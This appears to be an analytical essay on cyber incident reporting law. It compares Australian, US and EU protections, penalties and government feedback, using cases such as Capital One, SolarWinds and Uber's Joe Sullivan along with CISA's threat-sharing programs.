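The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) relies more heavily on limiting how agencies use reports. Agencies may use a business's report of a ransom payment only for listed purposes, such as helping the business recover, responding to the incident, briefing ministers and intelligence work. They may not use it to investigate or penalize the business for breaking other civil laws. These limits also bind any agency that receives the information from another. Similar rules cover what victims voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the government's response to major attacks.

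If the hospital group were Australian, the Act would bar the privacy regulator from using the group's ransom report to fine it for careless handling of records. But the regulator could still use its own powers to demand the group's logs and impose the same fine, because the Act doesn't change the group's liability.

The law doesn't make clear whether police can use a report to investigate the business that filed it. Paying a ransom to a gang under sanctions can be an offense, and the ban on using reports for enforcement doesn't cover criminal laws. But the list of permitted purposes doesn't clearly include an ordinary police investigation. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Cyber Security Act 2024 Compulsory Ransom Payment Reporting and Voluntary Disclosures* calls the drafting "far from clear". A court generally couldn't admit the report as evidence against the business, but investigators might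 still learn from it where to look.

Who receives a report may reassure companies as much as the legal text does. Ransom reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that doesn't act as a regulator, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware Payment Reporting*. NASA similarly collects reports from pilots but can't punish the pilots who file them.

| Protection | CIRCIA | 2015 Act | Australia |
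|---|---|---|---|
| Against lawsuits over reporting or sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ransom reports made in good faith |
| Against use as evidence | Yes, in any proceeding | No specific rule | Yes, except in cases such as false reports and official inquiries |
| Of legal privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in official inquiries and some court cases |
| Against regulators | Yes, unless they accept CISA reports as their own | Yes, for lawful activities | Yes, except to enforce the reporting law itself |
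| Against liability for the attack | No | No | No |

### The report that Capital One had to hand over

None of these protections can keep the facts of an attack secret. Patients suing the hospital group could question its engineers under oath, demand its logs and emails, and read its public filings. They might also get the report by the investigators the group hired to find out what went wrong, which would be much more useful to them.

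Capital One, a US bank, lost a dispute over such a report after a 2019 breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States. Its lawyers had hired Mandiant to investigate, and customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. The bank refused, citing the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. According to Willkie (2020), the court required the bank to show both that Mandiant wrote the report because a lawsuit was expected and that the report would have been substantially different if no lawsuit had been expected.

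Capital One failed the second part. It had hired Mandiant for much the same services before the breach, which suggested it would have commissioned a similar report anyway, as Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains. The bank had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order in June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020).

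CIRCIA would not have changed this result. A bank needs an investigation to repair its network whether or not it reports to CISA, so the investigators' report isn't created for the sole purpose of reporting to CISA. Other courts have ruled similarly, including a federal court in Washington that ordered disclosure in 2021 because the victim would have needed the investigation in the ordinary course of business, according to Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021).

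Companies responded by writing less down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, found that lawyers shape the response to an attack to preserve confidentiality, and that this can damage the victim's long-term security. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that lawyers placed tighter limits on written reports and recommendations from outside investigators after the Capital One ruling. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers also told the researchers that, before any attack, they tried to keep risk assessments from showing glaring weaknesses.

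Suppose the hospital group's investigators explain in a phone call how the attackers used the stolen account, and write nothing down. An engineer who joins the group a year later may never learn what happened, and an insurer can't find out which defenses failed. CISA may also get a less detailed report, since whoever fills in the form has to work from memory. CIRCIA lets the group record the facts safely in one place, its report to CISA. But because of the "sole purpose" rule, the safest course is to write a separate document for the engineers, and a cautious lawyer may advise against writing that one at all.

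### Does protection bring in more reports?

Industry groups take it for granted that legal protection encourages companies to share information. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators urged Congress to renew the 2015 Act for another ten years (Geller 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Australia's government made a similar assumption when it proposed its use limit to promote business confidence in sharing (Ferris, Brew and McGovern, *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*). These are predictions about how companies will behave, and the industry groups' members would benefit from the protection whether or not they shared more.

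The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues are better evidence, because lawyers described what they actually do, including practices that reflect badly on them. The interviews establish that fear of lawsuits reduces what companies write down, but not that protecting reports made to the government would reverse this, since the fear mostly concerns other documents. An Australian case suggests that lawyers can also delay cooperation. In 2021 Rachel Noble, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company that brought in lawyers when her agency offered help. After two weeks ASD could give the company only generic advice, and three months later attackers got in again. Noble was supporting a bill to give the government more power over such companies, and one case can't show how common the problem is.

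Pilots report far more when they have immunity, but their immunity spares them a penalty for the violation itself, which CIRCIA doesn't do. Where reporting is mandatory, protecting reports from use against the filer may affect their candor more than their number. Once CIRCIA is in force, CISA could look for this effect by comparing a company's report to it with the company's report on the same incident to an agency that offers no such protection. If the company tells CISA on day 3 which flaw the attackers used but tells the other agency that the cause is unknown, the protection is probably making its reports to CISA more candid.

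### Does a shield let careless companies off?

Critics worry that liability shields weaken deterrence. If the hospital group ignored a known flaw for a year and admits it to CISA, the health regulator can't use that admission to punish it. A company that expects this protection may spend less on security.

The usual reply is that the shield covers only the report, so the organization is still liable for the breach. In the earlier example, the group's lawyers put the chance of a $60 million settlement at 20%, an expected cost of $12 million. Suppose that without a shield, the report would help patients prove their case, raising the chance to 22% and the expected cost to $13.2 million. The shield removes the extra $1.2 million, which could easily determine how frank the group is. The remaining $12 million, about 91% of the total, still gives the group a reason to invest in security.

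This reply is convincing when the attack will become known anyway, as it will if a hospital has to notify 120,000 patients, but it is weaker when nobody would find out without the report. Suppose spies carry out 100 intrusions, copying research plans but disrupting nothing. Without a shield, companies report 30 of them, and regulators use the reports to penalize 10 companies for neglect. With a shield, companies report 60, but regulators can't use the reports to penalize anyone. If one in ten of the 30 extra reports leads to a warning worth $2 million, the gain is $6 million, which may or may not exceed the value of the harm that the 10 lost penalties would have deterred.

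Much therefore depends on whether a regulator can use a report as a lead. Suppose the health regulator reads about the neglected flaw, sends inspectors the next week and finds it for itself. CIRCIA bars only the use of information obtained "solely" from the report, but the group could argue that the inspectors came only because of the report. US prosecutors face a similar problem when a witness is compelled to testify in return for immunity. If they later charge the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. CIRCIA has no such rule for regulators, so courts may have to decide whether a report can prompt an inspection. If they allow it, companies will trust CIRCIA's protection less. If they forbid it, a careless company could gain some protection from inspection by reporting first, and the regulator would need a way to show that it had already planned to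 visit.

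## What happens to those who conceal an incident?

Legal protection makes reporting less risky, but a company may still stay silent if it faces no penalty for doing so. Of the four main sanctions that governments use, only the civil fine directly punishes a failure to report.

| Sanction | What leads to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request, then subpoena | Suspicion that a company has hidden an incident | CIRCIA |
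| Civil fine | A missing or late report | NIS2 |
| Action by a securities regulator | Misleading statements to investors | The SEC's cases over the SolarWinds attack |
| Criminal prosecution | Deliberate lies or obstruction | The conviction of Uber's security chief |

### CIRCIA has no fine for silence

The U.S. Code gives CISA four steps for dealing with a company that hasn't reported:

1. **Request.** If news stories or government information give CISA's director reason to believe that a company has hidden an incident or a ransom payment, the director may ask the company about it.
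2. **Subpoena.** If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director may demand the information. The director can't delegate this power.
3. **Lawsuit.** If the company ignores the subpoena, the director may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce it.
4. **Contempt.** The court may punish a company that still refuses.

If the hypothetical hospital group hid its attack for two years and then answered CISA's first request in full, it would have broken the law but would pay no penalty under CIRCIA. It would not face contempt either, because contempt punishes a company for defying a subpoena, not for failing to report the attack.

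The four steps don't apply to state and local governments, so CISA couldn't use them against a city that hid an attack on its own water utility. For other victims, CISA's director must consider how hard it was to tell whether the incident was reportable, which favors leniency as long as the definition of a substantial incident stays vague. CISA must publish a yearly count of its requests and subpoenas without naming the companies, so fear of embarrassment from the count won't push them to report.

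CISA's 2024 proposal relies on two penalties from other laws. Officials could refer a company that fails to report an incident for suspension from government contracts, which would matter more to a defense supplier than to a local power company. Anyone who knowingly lies in a report could go to prison for up to five years, so lying to CISA would be much riskier than not reporting at all.

A Senate bill of July 2021 would have allowed harsher penalties, with fines of up to 0.5% of a company's annual revenue for each day of violation. For the hospital group, that would have meant up to $10 million a day. Congress instead chose subpoenas, which industry groups preferred.

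### Europe's maximum fines

NIS2 requires EU countries to set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for organizations it classes as essential, such as big hospitals and power companies. For those it classes as important, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. If the hospital group were European, it could face a fine of 2% of its $2 billion revenue, or $40 million. Authorities can also seek a temporary ban on the chief executive of an essential organization that ignores their orders.

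Actual fines can be far smaller than the maximum. GDPR has a similar maximum for reporting a data breach late, €10 million or 2% of turnover. In December 2018 criminals tricked hotel staff into giving up their Booking.com log-ins and accessed the details of more than 4,000 customers. The company learned of this in January 2019 but reported it 22 days late, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €475,000. Booking's parent company had revenue of about $15 billion in 2019, so 2% would have been roughly $300 million, more than 500 times the actual fine.

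### Four companies that played down an attack

In October 2024 the SEC penalized four companies breached by the SolarWinds hackers. It accused them of misleading investors about what the hackers had done, not of failing to prevent it. Security Magazine's *4 organizations charged with misleading cyber disclosures* lists the penalties, which total just under $7 million.

| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What the SEC said it left out |
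|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys, an IT services company | $4 million | Attacks were a hypothetical risk | Two actual intrusions, in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya, a communications company | $1 million | Hackers had read a "limited number" of emails | They had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point, a security company | $995,000 | Intrusions were a risk, in generic terms much like its earlier filings | The new risks that followed from its own compromise |
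| Mimecast, an email security company | $990,000 | Hackers had broken in | What kind of code they stole, and how many customers' credentials they reached |

The details come partly from PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures* and Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures on SolarWinds Hack*. Unisys paid the most and was the only one the SEC also accused of lacking proper procedures for getting such information into its filings. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC alleged negligence rather than intentional fraud and charged no individuals, according to Davis Polk's *SEC charges public companies with inadequate disclosures*.

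Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. According to Perkins Coie, they called the cases "a hindsight review to second-guess the disclosure" and argued that the missing details were immaterial. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for Mimecast, which had told investors about the attack and was fined for leaving out details. It is much less so for Unisys, because a company that has already lost data can't honestly call the risk hypothetical.

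The cases also show a weakness of relying on securities law to punish concealment. The law mainly forbids misleading statements, not silence, so a company that describes an attack misleadingly may be in more trouble than one that never mentions it. Item 1.05 partly addresses this problem, but only for material incidents at listed companies.

### How large must a fine be?

A company that thinks only about money will compare what disclosure costs with what it can expect to pay for concealment:

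expected penalty = fine × chance of detection

Suppose spies copy research data from the hospital group without disrupting anything, and disclosing the theft would cost the group $3 million in legal fees, lawsuits and lost business. Reporting the theft is cheaper than concealing it when the expected penalty for concealment exceeds $3 million, so the fine must be larger than $3 million divided by the chance of detection.

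| Chance of detection | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | $150 million |
| 5% | $60 million |
| 10% | $30 million |
| 25% | $12 million |
| 75% | $4 million |

If the group expected to pay the $40 million maximum, the fine would deter it from concealing an incident only if the chance of detection were above 7.5%. If it expected a fine like Unisys's $4 million, the chance would have to be above 75%. A fine the size of Booking's wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

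In this formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But the formula leaves out a cost. If the theft comes to light, the group pays the fine and also suffers the lawsuits and lost business it was trying to avoid. Its expected cost of concealment is therefore:

chance of detection × (fine + cost of disclosure)

With a $4 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of concealing an incident is $700,000. Doubling the fine raises it to $1.1 million, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to $1.4 million. Under CIRCIA, where the fine is zero, a 10% chance of detection still produces an expected cost of $300,000, but that is only a tenth of what disclosure would cost.

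Raising the legal maximum may do less than either, because companies judge their risk by the fines that regulators actually impose. Managers may also ignore a huge fine that will probably never come or will come after they have left. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people than that the severity of the punishment does. Most of that research concerns street crime and policing, so it is only suggestive for hospitals and software companies.

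A government can raise the chance of detection by requiring suppliers as well as customers to report, since one may report what the other hides. It can also pay employees to come forward. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee who exposed Unisys could have earned between $400,000 and $1.2 million. The other three penalties were too small on their own to qualify for an award. CIRCIA has no fines that could fund such awards.

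### The case against SolarWinds and its security chief

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, who usually had no part in the decision to hide an attack. Regulators and prosecutors have therefore also taken action against individuals.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its head of information security. It was the agency's first formal action against a security chief, according to Alston & Bird. The SEC made several claims:

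- A statement on SolarWinds' website described strong passwords and access controls that the company didn't have.
- Its filings before the attack warned of cyber risks only in general terms.
- Its December 2020 filing, which announced the attack, understated what the company knew.
- Its weak security broke a law requiring "internal accounting controls".
- It lacked adequate procedures for passing information about incidents to the people who write its filings.

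In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed all of these claims except the one about the website. He held that accounting controls cover financial records, not network security. He also rejected the claims that the company's securities filings were false and that its disclosure procedures had failed (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). SolarWinds had announced the attack within two days of learning about the tampered update, and the judge thought the SEC's criticism of that announcement relied on hindsight.

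The website claim could still have gone to trial. In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, but the commissioners had to approve the deal. Instead, on November 20, the SEC dropped the case for good. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up any claim to recover their legal fees from the government.

The SEC has never fully explained why it dropped the case. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion", and the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Its court filing also mentions the 2024 ruling. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes that the SEC had earlier planned to go to trial, and that its new enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, signed the filing herself. The most likely explanation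 is that new leaders saw little value in what remained of the case. No court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

### The Uber cover-up

The criminal case against Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, involved much more deliberate concealment. The appeal ruling in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) sets out the facts.

In 2014 a hacker found a log-in key that someone at Uber had left in publicly posted code, and used it to copy data on tens of thousands of drivers from the company's cloud storage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Uber's security. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, in 2015. He presented to the FTC's staff, testified about how Uber encrypted its data, and supervised at least two of Uber's official statements to the agency.

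In late 2016 hackers broke into Uber's private code, found similar keys and copied the names and license numbers of some 600,000 people, along with data on tens of millions of customers. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Instead, Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty program, which is meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that Sullivan helped draft. The agreement described the theft as research and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded any data.

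Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement but did not tell the company's general counsel. He later approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had recently copied unencrypted files. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach more than a year after it happened.

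In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. In May 2023 the judge gave him three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next person in his position should expect to go to prison. Uber had already paid US states $148 million over the breach.

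A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion in November. Sullivan had made three main arguments:

- **He had no personal duty to tell the FTC.** The court replied that Uber had one, and that no jury could have convicted him without also finding that he caused Uber to break it.
- **The jury should have received a separate instruction to look for a link between his conduct and the investigation.** The court held that the existing instructions already implied one.
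- **The agreement made the hackers' access lawful after the fact.** The court held that access is either authorized or not at the moment it happens. Otherwise, it noted, thieves could steal data and then demand a pardon along with the ransom.

Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review the question about jury instructions. The government opposed his petition on May 26, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), and the Court denied it on June 29. The Trump administration's Justice Department defended this conviction six months after the SEC abandoned its case against Brown. CISA had no reporting duties to enforce under CIRCIA in 2026 because they had not yet taken effect.

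### Does personal liability backfire?

Many security officers think cases like these do harm. A security chief rarely controls the budget or has the final say on what a company discloses, yet may be the one taken to court. Kalanick knew about the payment to the hackers, and prosecutors never charged him. If the job carries a risk of prosecution, experienced people may leave it, and those who stay may write less down. The SEC's complaint against SolarWinds quoted private messages in which employees disparaged the company's security, so employees elsewhere have a reason not to put similar worries in writing.

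Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* (2024) reports "significant angst" among security practitioners over the SEC's actions, and Sivesind's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* (2025) describes a wave of relief when the agency dropped the case. Neither article shows that people have left the profession. There is better evidence that legal fears affect what gets written down. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they limit what investigators write after an attack, though mainly because they fear lawsuits from customers rather than prosecution.

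Prosecutors reply that they punish lies, not breaches. This is convincing in Sullivan's case, where the jury had to find that he intentionally tried to obstruct an investigation he knew about, not that Uber's security was poor. The threat of a fine on Uber might not have stopped him, because he was hiding the facts from the company's own general counsel. The reply is less convincing for SolarWinds, where the SEC tried to treat weak security as an accounting violation and a hurried first announcement as fraud.

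Suppose the hospital group's head of security tells the board on day 12 that attackers have copied 120,000 records, and the board decides to keep quiet. The head of security hasn't lied to anyone, and silence alone isn't misprision, because courts generally require an active step to conceal a felony. If the head of security then deletes the logs or tells the health regulator that no records are missing, prosecution seems fair. A law could state this distinction by limiting personal penalties to people who knowingly deceive the government and protecting employees who report an attack honestly to their superiors. The board's silence would still need a penalty, and a fine on the company seems right, provided someone is likely to find out about the breach.

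## What do governments give back to those who report?

Fines make silence riskier and legal protection makes reporting safer, but neither gives a victim anything it can use. Governments also offer benefits in return for reports, at least on paper. The hypothetical hospital group could hope for five:

| Benefit | Example | Must the group report to get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help during the attack | An analyst explains how to lock out the stolen account | Usually |
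| Warning of related attacks | CISA tells the group that intruders have entered other hospitals through the same IT provider | No |
| Technical indicators | A list of hostile addresses to block | No |
| Recovered money | The FBI freezes a fraudulent bank transfer | Yes |
| Analysis of trends | A quarterly report shows which defenses stop ransomware | No |

A benefit that the group can get without reporting may protect it well, but it gives the group no reason to report.

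### What the law promises

Of the laws compared here, NIS2 offers the victim the most. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the national authority or response team must give the victim initial feedback on the incident without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. If the victim asks for advice on limiting the damage or for further technical support, the authority or team must provide that too. If the incident looks criminal, it must also explain how to report the incident to the police.

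If the hospital group sent its early warning at the deadline, on the morning of day 11, it could expect an answer by the morning of day 12. That is early enough to be useful, because its investigators would still be finding out what the attackers had taken. But the answer is due by then only "where possible", so an overloaded team could reply later, and the article on reporting sets no penalty for a slow reply.

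Most of CIRCIA's benefits go to organizations other than the one that reports. The U.S. Code requires CISA to send "timely, actionable, and anonymized reports" of attackers' campaigns to others, including infrastructure owners, state governments, security companies and researchers. As far as practicable, these must include indicators, defensive advice and context. The section that lists these duties doesn't require CISA to respond to the company that reported the incident, although CISA must set up ways for companies to comment on how it can best support them.

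Once the final rule is in force, CISA's director must also brief congressional leaders every month. Each briefing must include the number of reports received and a summary of the government's known uses of them. If CISA published even part of that summary, companies could see whether their reports had led to anything. By 2024 the Department of Homeland Security had carried out every CIRCIA requirement that applied to it except issuing the final rule, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). This work was all preparation, because no company has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA.

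### The indicator feed that lost its users

The longest record of what the US government gives back comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that started in 2016 under the 2015 Act. Participants' computers exchange indicators automatically in a standard format. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has audited the service repeatedly, and the yearly figures come from its *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The indicator counts include defensive advice in the same format.

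| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

One federal agency's departure caused most of the 93% fall in indicators, according to a 2024 audit covered in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The agency had supplied about 9 million indicators, and it cited unspecified security concerns about moving data into the system. The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep them. In May 2022 CISA stopped promoting the service and didn't explain why, and at least one major organization learned of the service only through its own research. But the pause can't be the main reason participants left, because half of them had already gone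 by the end of 2021.

The recovery in 2024 came largely from one private security platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also probably counts many indicators twice, because it adds the two collections together.

Numbers like these are weak evidence of whether the indicators helped anyone. The eight participating organizations that auditors interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) said that most indicators came with too little context to act on. Suppose the hospital group receives an internet address with no explanation of why it is hostile or whether attackers still use it. Blocking it might stop an intruder or cut off a laboratory that sends the hospital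 test results. Participants did receive false alarms, including harmless addresses. CISA has since added a score that shows how far it can corroborate each indicator, so participants can filter out the doubtful ones. The auditors also couldn't verify how many indicators CISA had shared in 2019 and 2020, so the size of the later fall is uncertain.

Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit were more positive and called the service useful. But only 10 of the 135 the auditors contacted gave feedback, and organizations that found the service useless had probably left or had little reason to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024. The cost per organization protected is lower, because some participants pass the indicators on to their own members or customers. None of these audits measured how many attacks the service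 had prevented.

GAO has asked CISA to assess whether its current mix of sharing methods is the best one and whether to retire some of them, according to MeriTalk.

### Warnings before the ransom note

The evidence is better for programs that contact a particular victim about a particular danger.

| Program | What officials counted | What they know about results |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's ransomware warnings | More than 4,300 since late 2022 | Many of the first 60 recipients removed the intruders in time; the $9 billion in prevented damage is an estimate |
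| FBI freezes on stolen transfers | 3,900 cases in 2025 | Banks froze $679 million of $1.16 billion |
| FBI warnings to victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud | 3,780 people in 2025 | 78% didn't know that they were being defrauded; the $225 million in savings is an estimate |
| UK Early Warning service | 34 million alerts in the 2022 annual review | No outcomes given |

Ransomware gangs often spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt anything. If a researcher watching a gang's server sees a school district's network connect to it, the researcher can tip off CISA, which identifies the victim and calls to warn it. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) credits researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies for the program. The number of warnings grew from about 1,200 in 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive, to more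 than 2,100 in 2024, according to CISA. The 2023 recipients included more than 150 health care organizations.

A warning succeeds if the recipient removes the intruders before they encrypt or steal anything. An early account in Cybersecurity Dive reports that "many" of the first 60 recipients did so, but gives no number. *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* (DeGrazia) gives the $9 billion estimate, but says only that the warnings "potentially" prevented that much damage. The estimate works out at about $2.1 million per warning, which seems high for an average, since some recipients would have caught the intruders themselves and others must have been warned too late.

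A related CISA program warns organizations about flaws that ransomware gangs often exploit, before an attack occurs. Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023) describes what each notice contains: the make and model of the device, its internet address, how CISA found the flaw and how to fix it. Participants in the automated service complained that it lacked this context. CISA's regional staff deliver the notices, and recipients can check by email that the sender is genuine.

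The FBI's freezes of stolen wire transfers have the best-documented result. A company that has wired money to a thief asks its bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the account details. An FBI team then works with the banks to freeze the money before the thief can move it. Security Point Break (2026) gives the 2025 success rate as 58%. The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States, based on figures from IC3, the FBI's complaint center, and about 53% for the remaining cases, presumably transfers abroad. These rates cover only the cases the team took on, and frozen money has not yet been returned to the victim. Americans lost about $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the frozen money equals about 3% of the total.

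The program also rewards the victim for reporting quickly, which few of the other programs do. If the attackers had used the hospital group's email to redirect a $2 million supplier payment, a complaint within hours might have saved most of the money. The program would be little help with a ransom paid in cryptocurrency.

FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* reports that about four in five of the fraud victims the FBI warned did not know they were victims. Those people could not have reported the fraud themselves. Warnings are most valuable in such cases, which are also where a reporting duty is least useful.

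Britain's Early Warning service is free to any UK organization. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sends registered organizations tailored email alerts based on threat information, some of which isn't available elsewhere, according to Jerroms' *Could Early Warning from NCSC Help Your Defences Against Cyber Threats?* (2026). NCSC (2022) counted 34 million alerts, ranging from actual attacks to open ports, which are potential weaknesses rather than attacks. Sign-ups rose by 90% that year. In October 2025 ministers asked the heads of the country's largest listed companies to register, as Osborne Clarke notes. Organizations don't have to report anything to get the alerts, so the service may prevent attacks without generating any reports.

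Most of these warnings come from researchers and other private sources, not from mandatory reports. They are good evidence that fast, specific warnings can help, but they can't show that a reporting duty would produce more of them.

### How a report becomes a warning

Suppose CISA receives the hospital group's CIRCIA report on day 13. The information has to pass through five steps before it can help protect the IT provider's other customers.

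| Step | What officials do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Receive the report, directly or through another agency | The group leaves out the odd log-ins |
| Triage | Decide whether the attackers are still active | Nobody is free to read the report that day |
| Removal of identity | Take out the group's name and any personal details unrelated to the threat | A cautious reviewer also removes the IT provider's name |
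| Matching | Find another hospital that reported similar log-ins | The two reports describe them differently, or the other account is classified |
| Release | Tell the provider's other customers what to look for | Officials can't declassify a key detail, or the customers' software can't read the file |

Removing identities from reports can make it harder to match related attacks. If a reviewer deletes the IT provider's name before the analyst sees the report, the analyst loses the best clue that two attacks are related. The agency could avoid this by keeping the full report for its own analysts and editing only the copy it releases. Even then, naming the provider in that copy might reveal the victim if the provider has only three hospital customers.

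IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, documents problems at the release step. The Treasury usually received threat information from other agencies in classified form, and those agencies often removed the context when they declassified it. The Commerce and Justice Departments had no way to move indicators from classified to ordinary systems. CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with private partners in 2023 but none in 2024, because it had decided that the results did not justify the cost.

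Legal caution and poor data also slow information sharing. Some companies told the Justice Department that sharing could raise antitrust problems or lead to trouble with regulators, although the 2015 Act addresses both fears. Energy companies complained of fatigue from the number of indicators they received. According to CISA, recipients mind the volume less than the poor labeling, which makes it hard for a hospital, for example, to pick out the indicators that matter to hospitals.

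The inspectors general nevertheless concluded that agencies generally shared information in time, and DHS OIG found no delays in a sample of 34 indicators. The Treasury's security center disagreed, saying that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Both accounts could be right if CISA passes indicators on promptly but receives them late. For the organization at risk, only the total delay matters. If a warning loses half its value every three days, as in the slower of the earlier examples, it has lost more than 99% after three weeks.

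Small failures at each step also compound. If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, only about a third of the reports that could have produced a warning will do so. Making one step work every time would raise that share only to 41%, so an agency that buys better software but has nobody to call the victims will see little improvement.

The trend analysis that governments publish can also be hard to use. In February 2026, CERT.at (2026), Austria's national response team, complained that the EU's published incident statistics appeared to combine reports made under different laws without labeling them. The team wanted to know how many reports to expect once Austria's NIS2 law took effect later that year, but it couldn't tell from the charts.

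### Does CISA have the staff?

CISA lost about 1,000 people in 2025, roughly a third of its workforce. *CISA's Ransomware Early Warning Program Lost Its Architect*, a law firm blog post by Patel, reports that David Stern, who had led the ransomware warnings, resigned that December rather than accept a forced transfer to the disaster relief agency in Boston. The post also puts CISA's vacancy rate at 40%. The warning program relies on researchers' trust and on phone calls to strangers, so it is especially vulnerable to losing the person who built it. It is unclear whether the number of warnings has fallen since he left.

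In September 2026, CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). That would replace about a quarter of the people it lost in 2025, as the agency prepares to receive mandatory reports.

Answering every report would take CISA only about 35 full-time employees, if an analyst spent four hours on each one checking for related attacks and writing back to the victim. CISA expects about 15,800 reportable incidents a year, so the work would total about 63,000 hours. Attacks that hit many victims at once would be harder to handle. Replying to all 2,773 victims of the MOVEit attacks would have taken about 11,000 hours, most of them within a few weeks, so CISA would need a shorter standard reply for mass attacks.

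### Would better feedback bring in more reports?

Skeptics argue that companies gain little by reporting, which seems right for many large ones. A large hospital group will hire professional investigators within hours and may already buy better threat intelligence than the government's, so CISA's advice adds little. A quarterly trend report arrives long after the crisis. The argument is weaker for a rural clinic with one IT employee, for whom a free call with an expert could be the only outside help available.

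The usual reply is that reporting mainly benefits others. In the earlier example of the hundred companies, reporting left the victim $150,000 worse off, but its warning was worth $2 million to everyone else. The report would therefore break even overall with just a 7.5% chance of producing a timely warning. However, this calculation applies only to reports that contain something useful, and most reports probably don't. The argument also depends on the agency sending out warnings, since otherwise companies bear the cost of reporting and nobody benefits.

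In the same example, feedback alone would change the victim's decision only if the government's help were worth $200,000 instead of $50,000. If the victim also had legal protection, the help would have to be worth $80,000. Feedback therefore seems more promising as an addition to legal protection than as a substitute for it.

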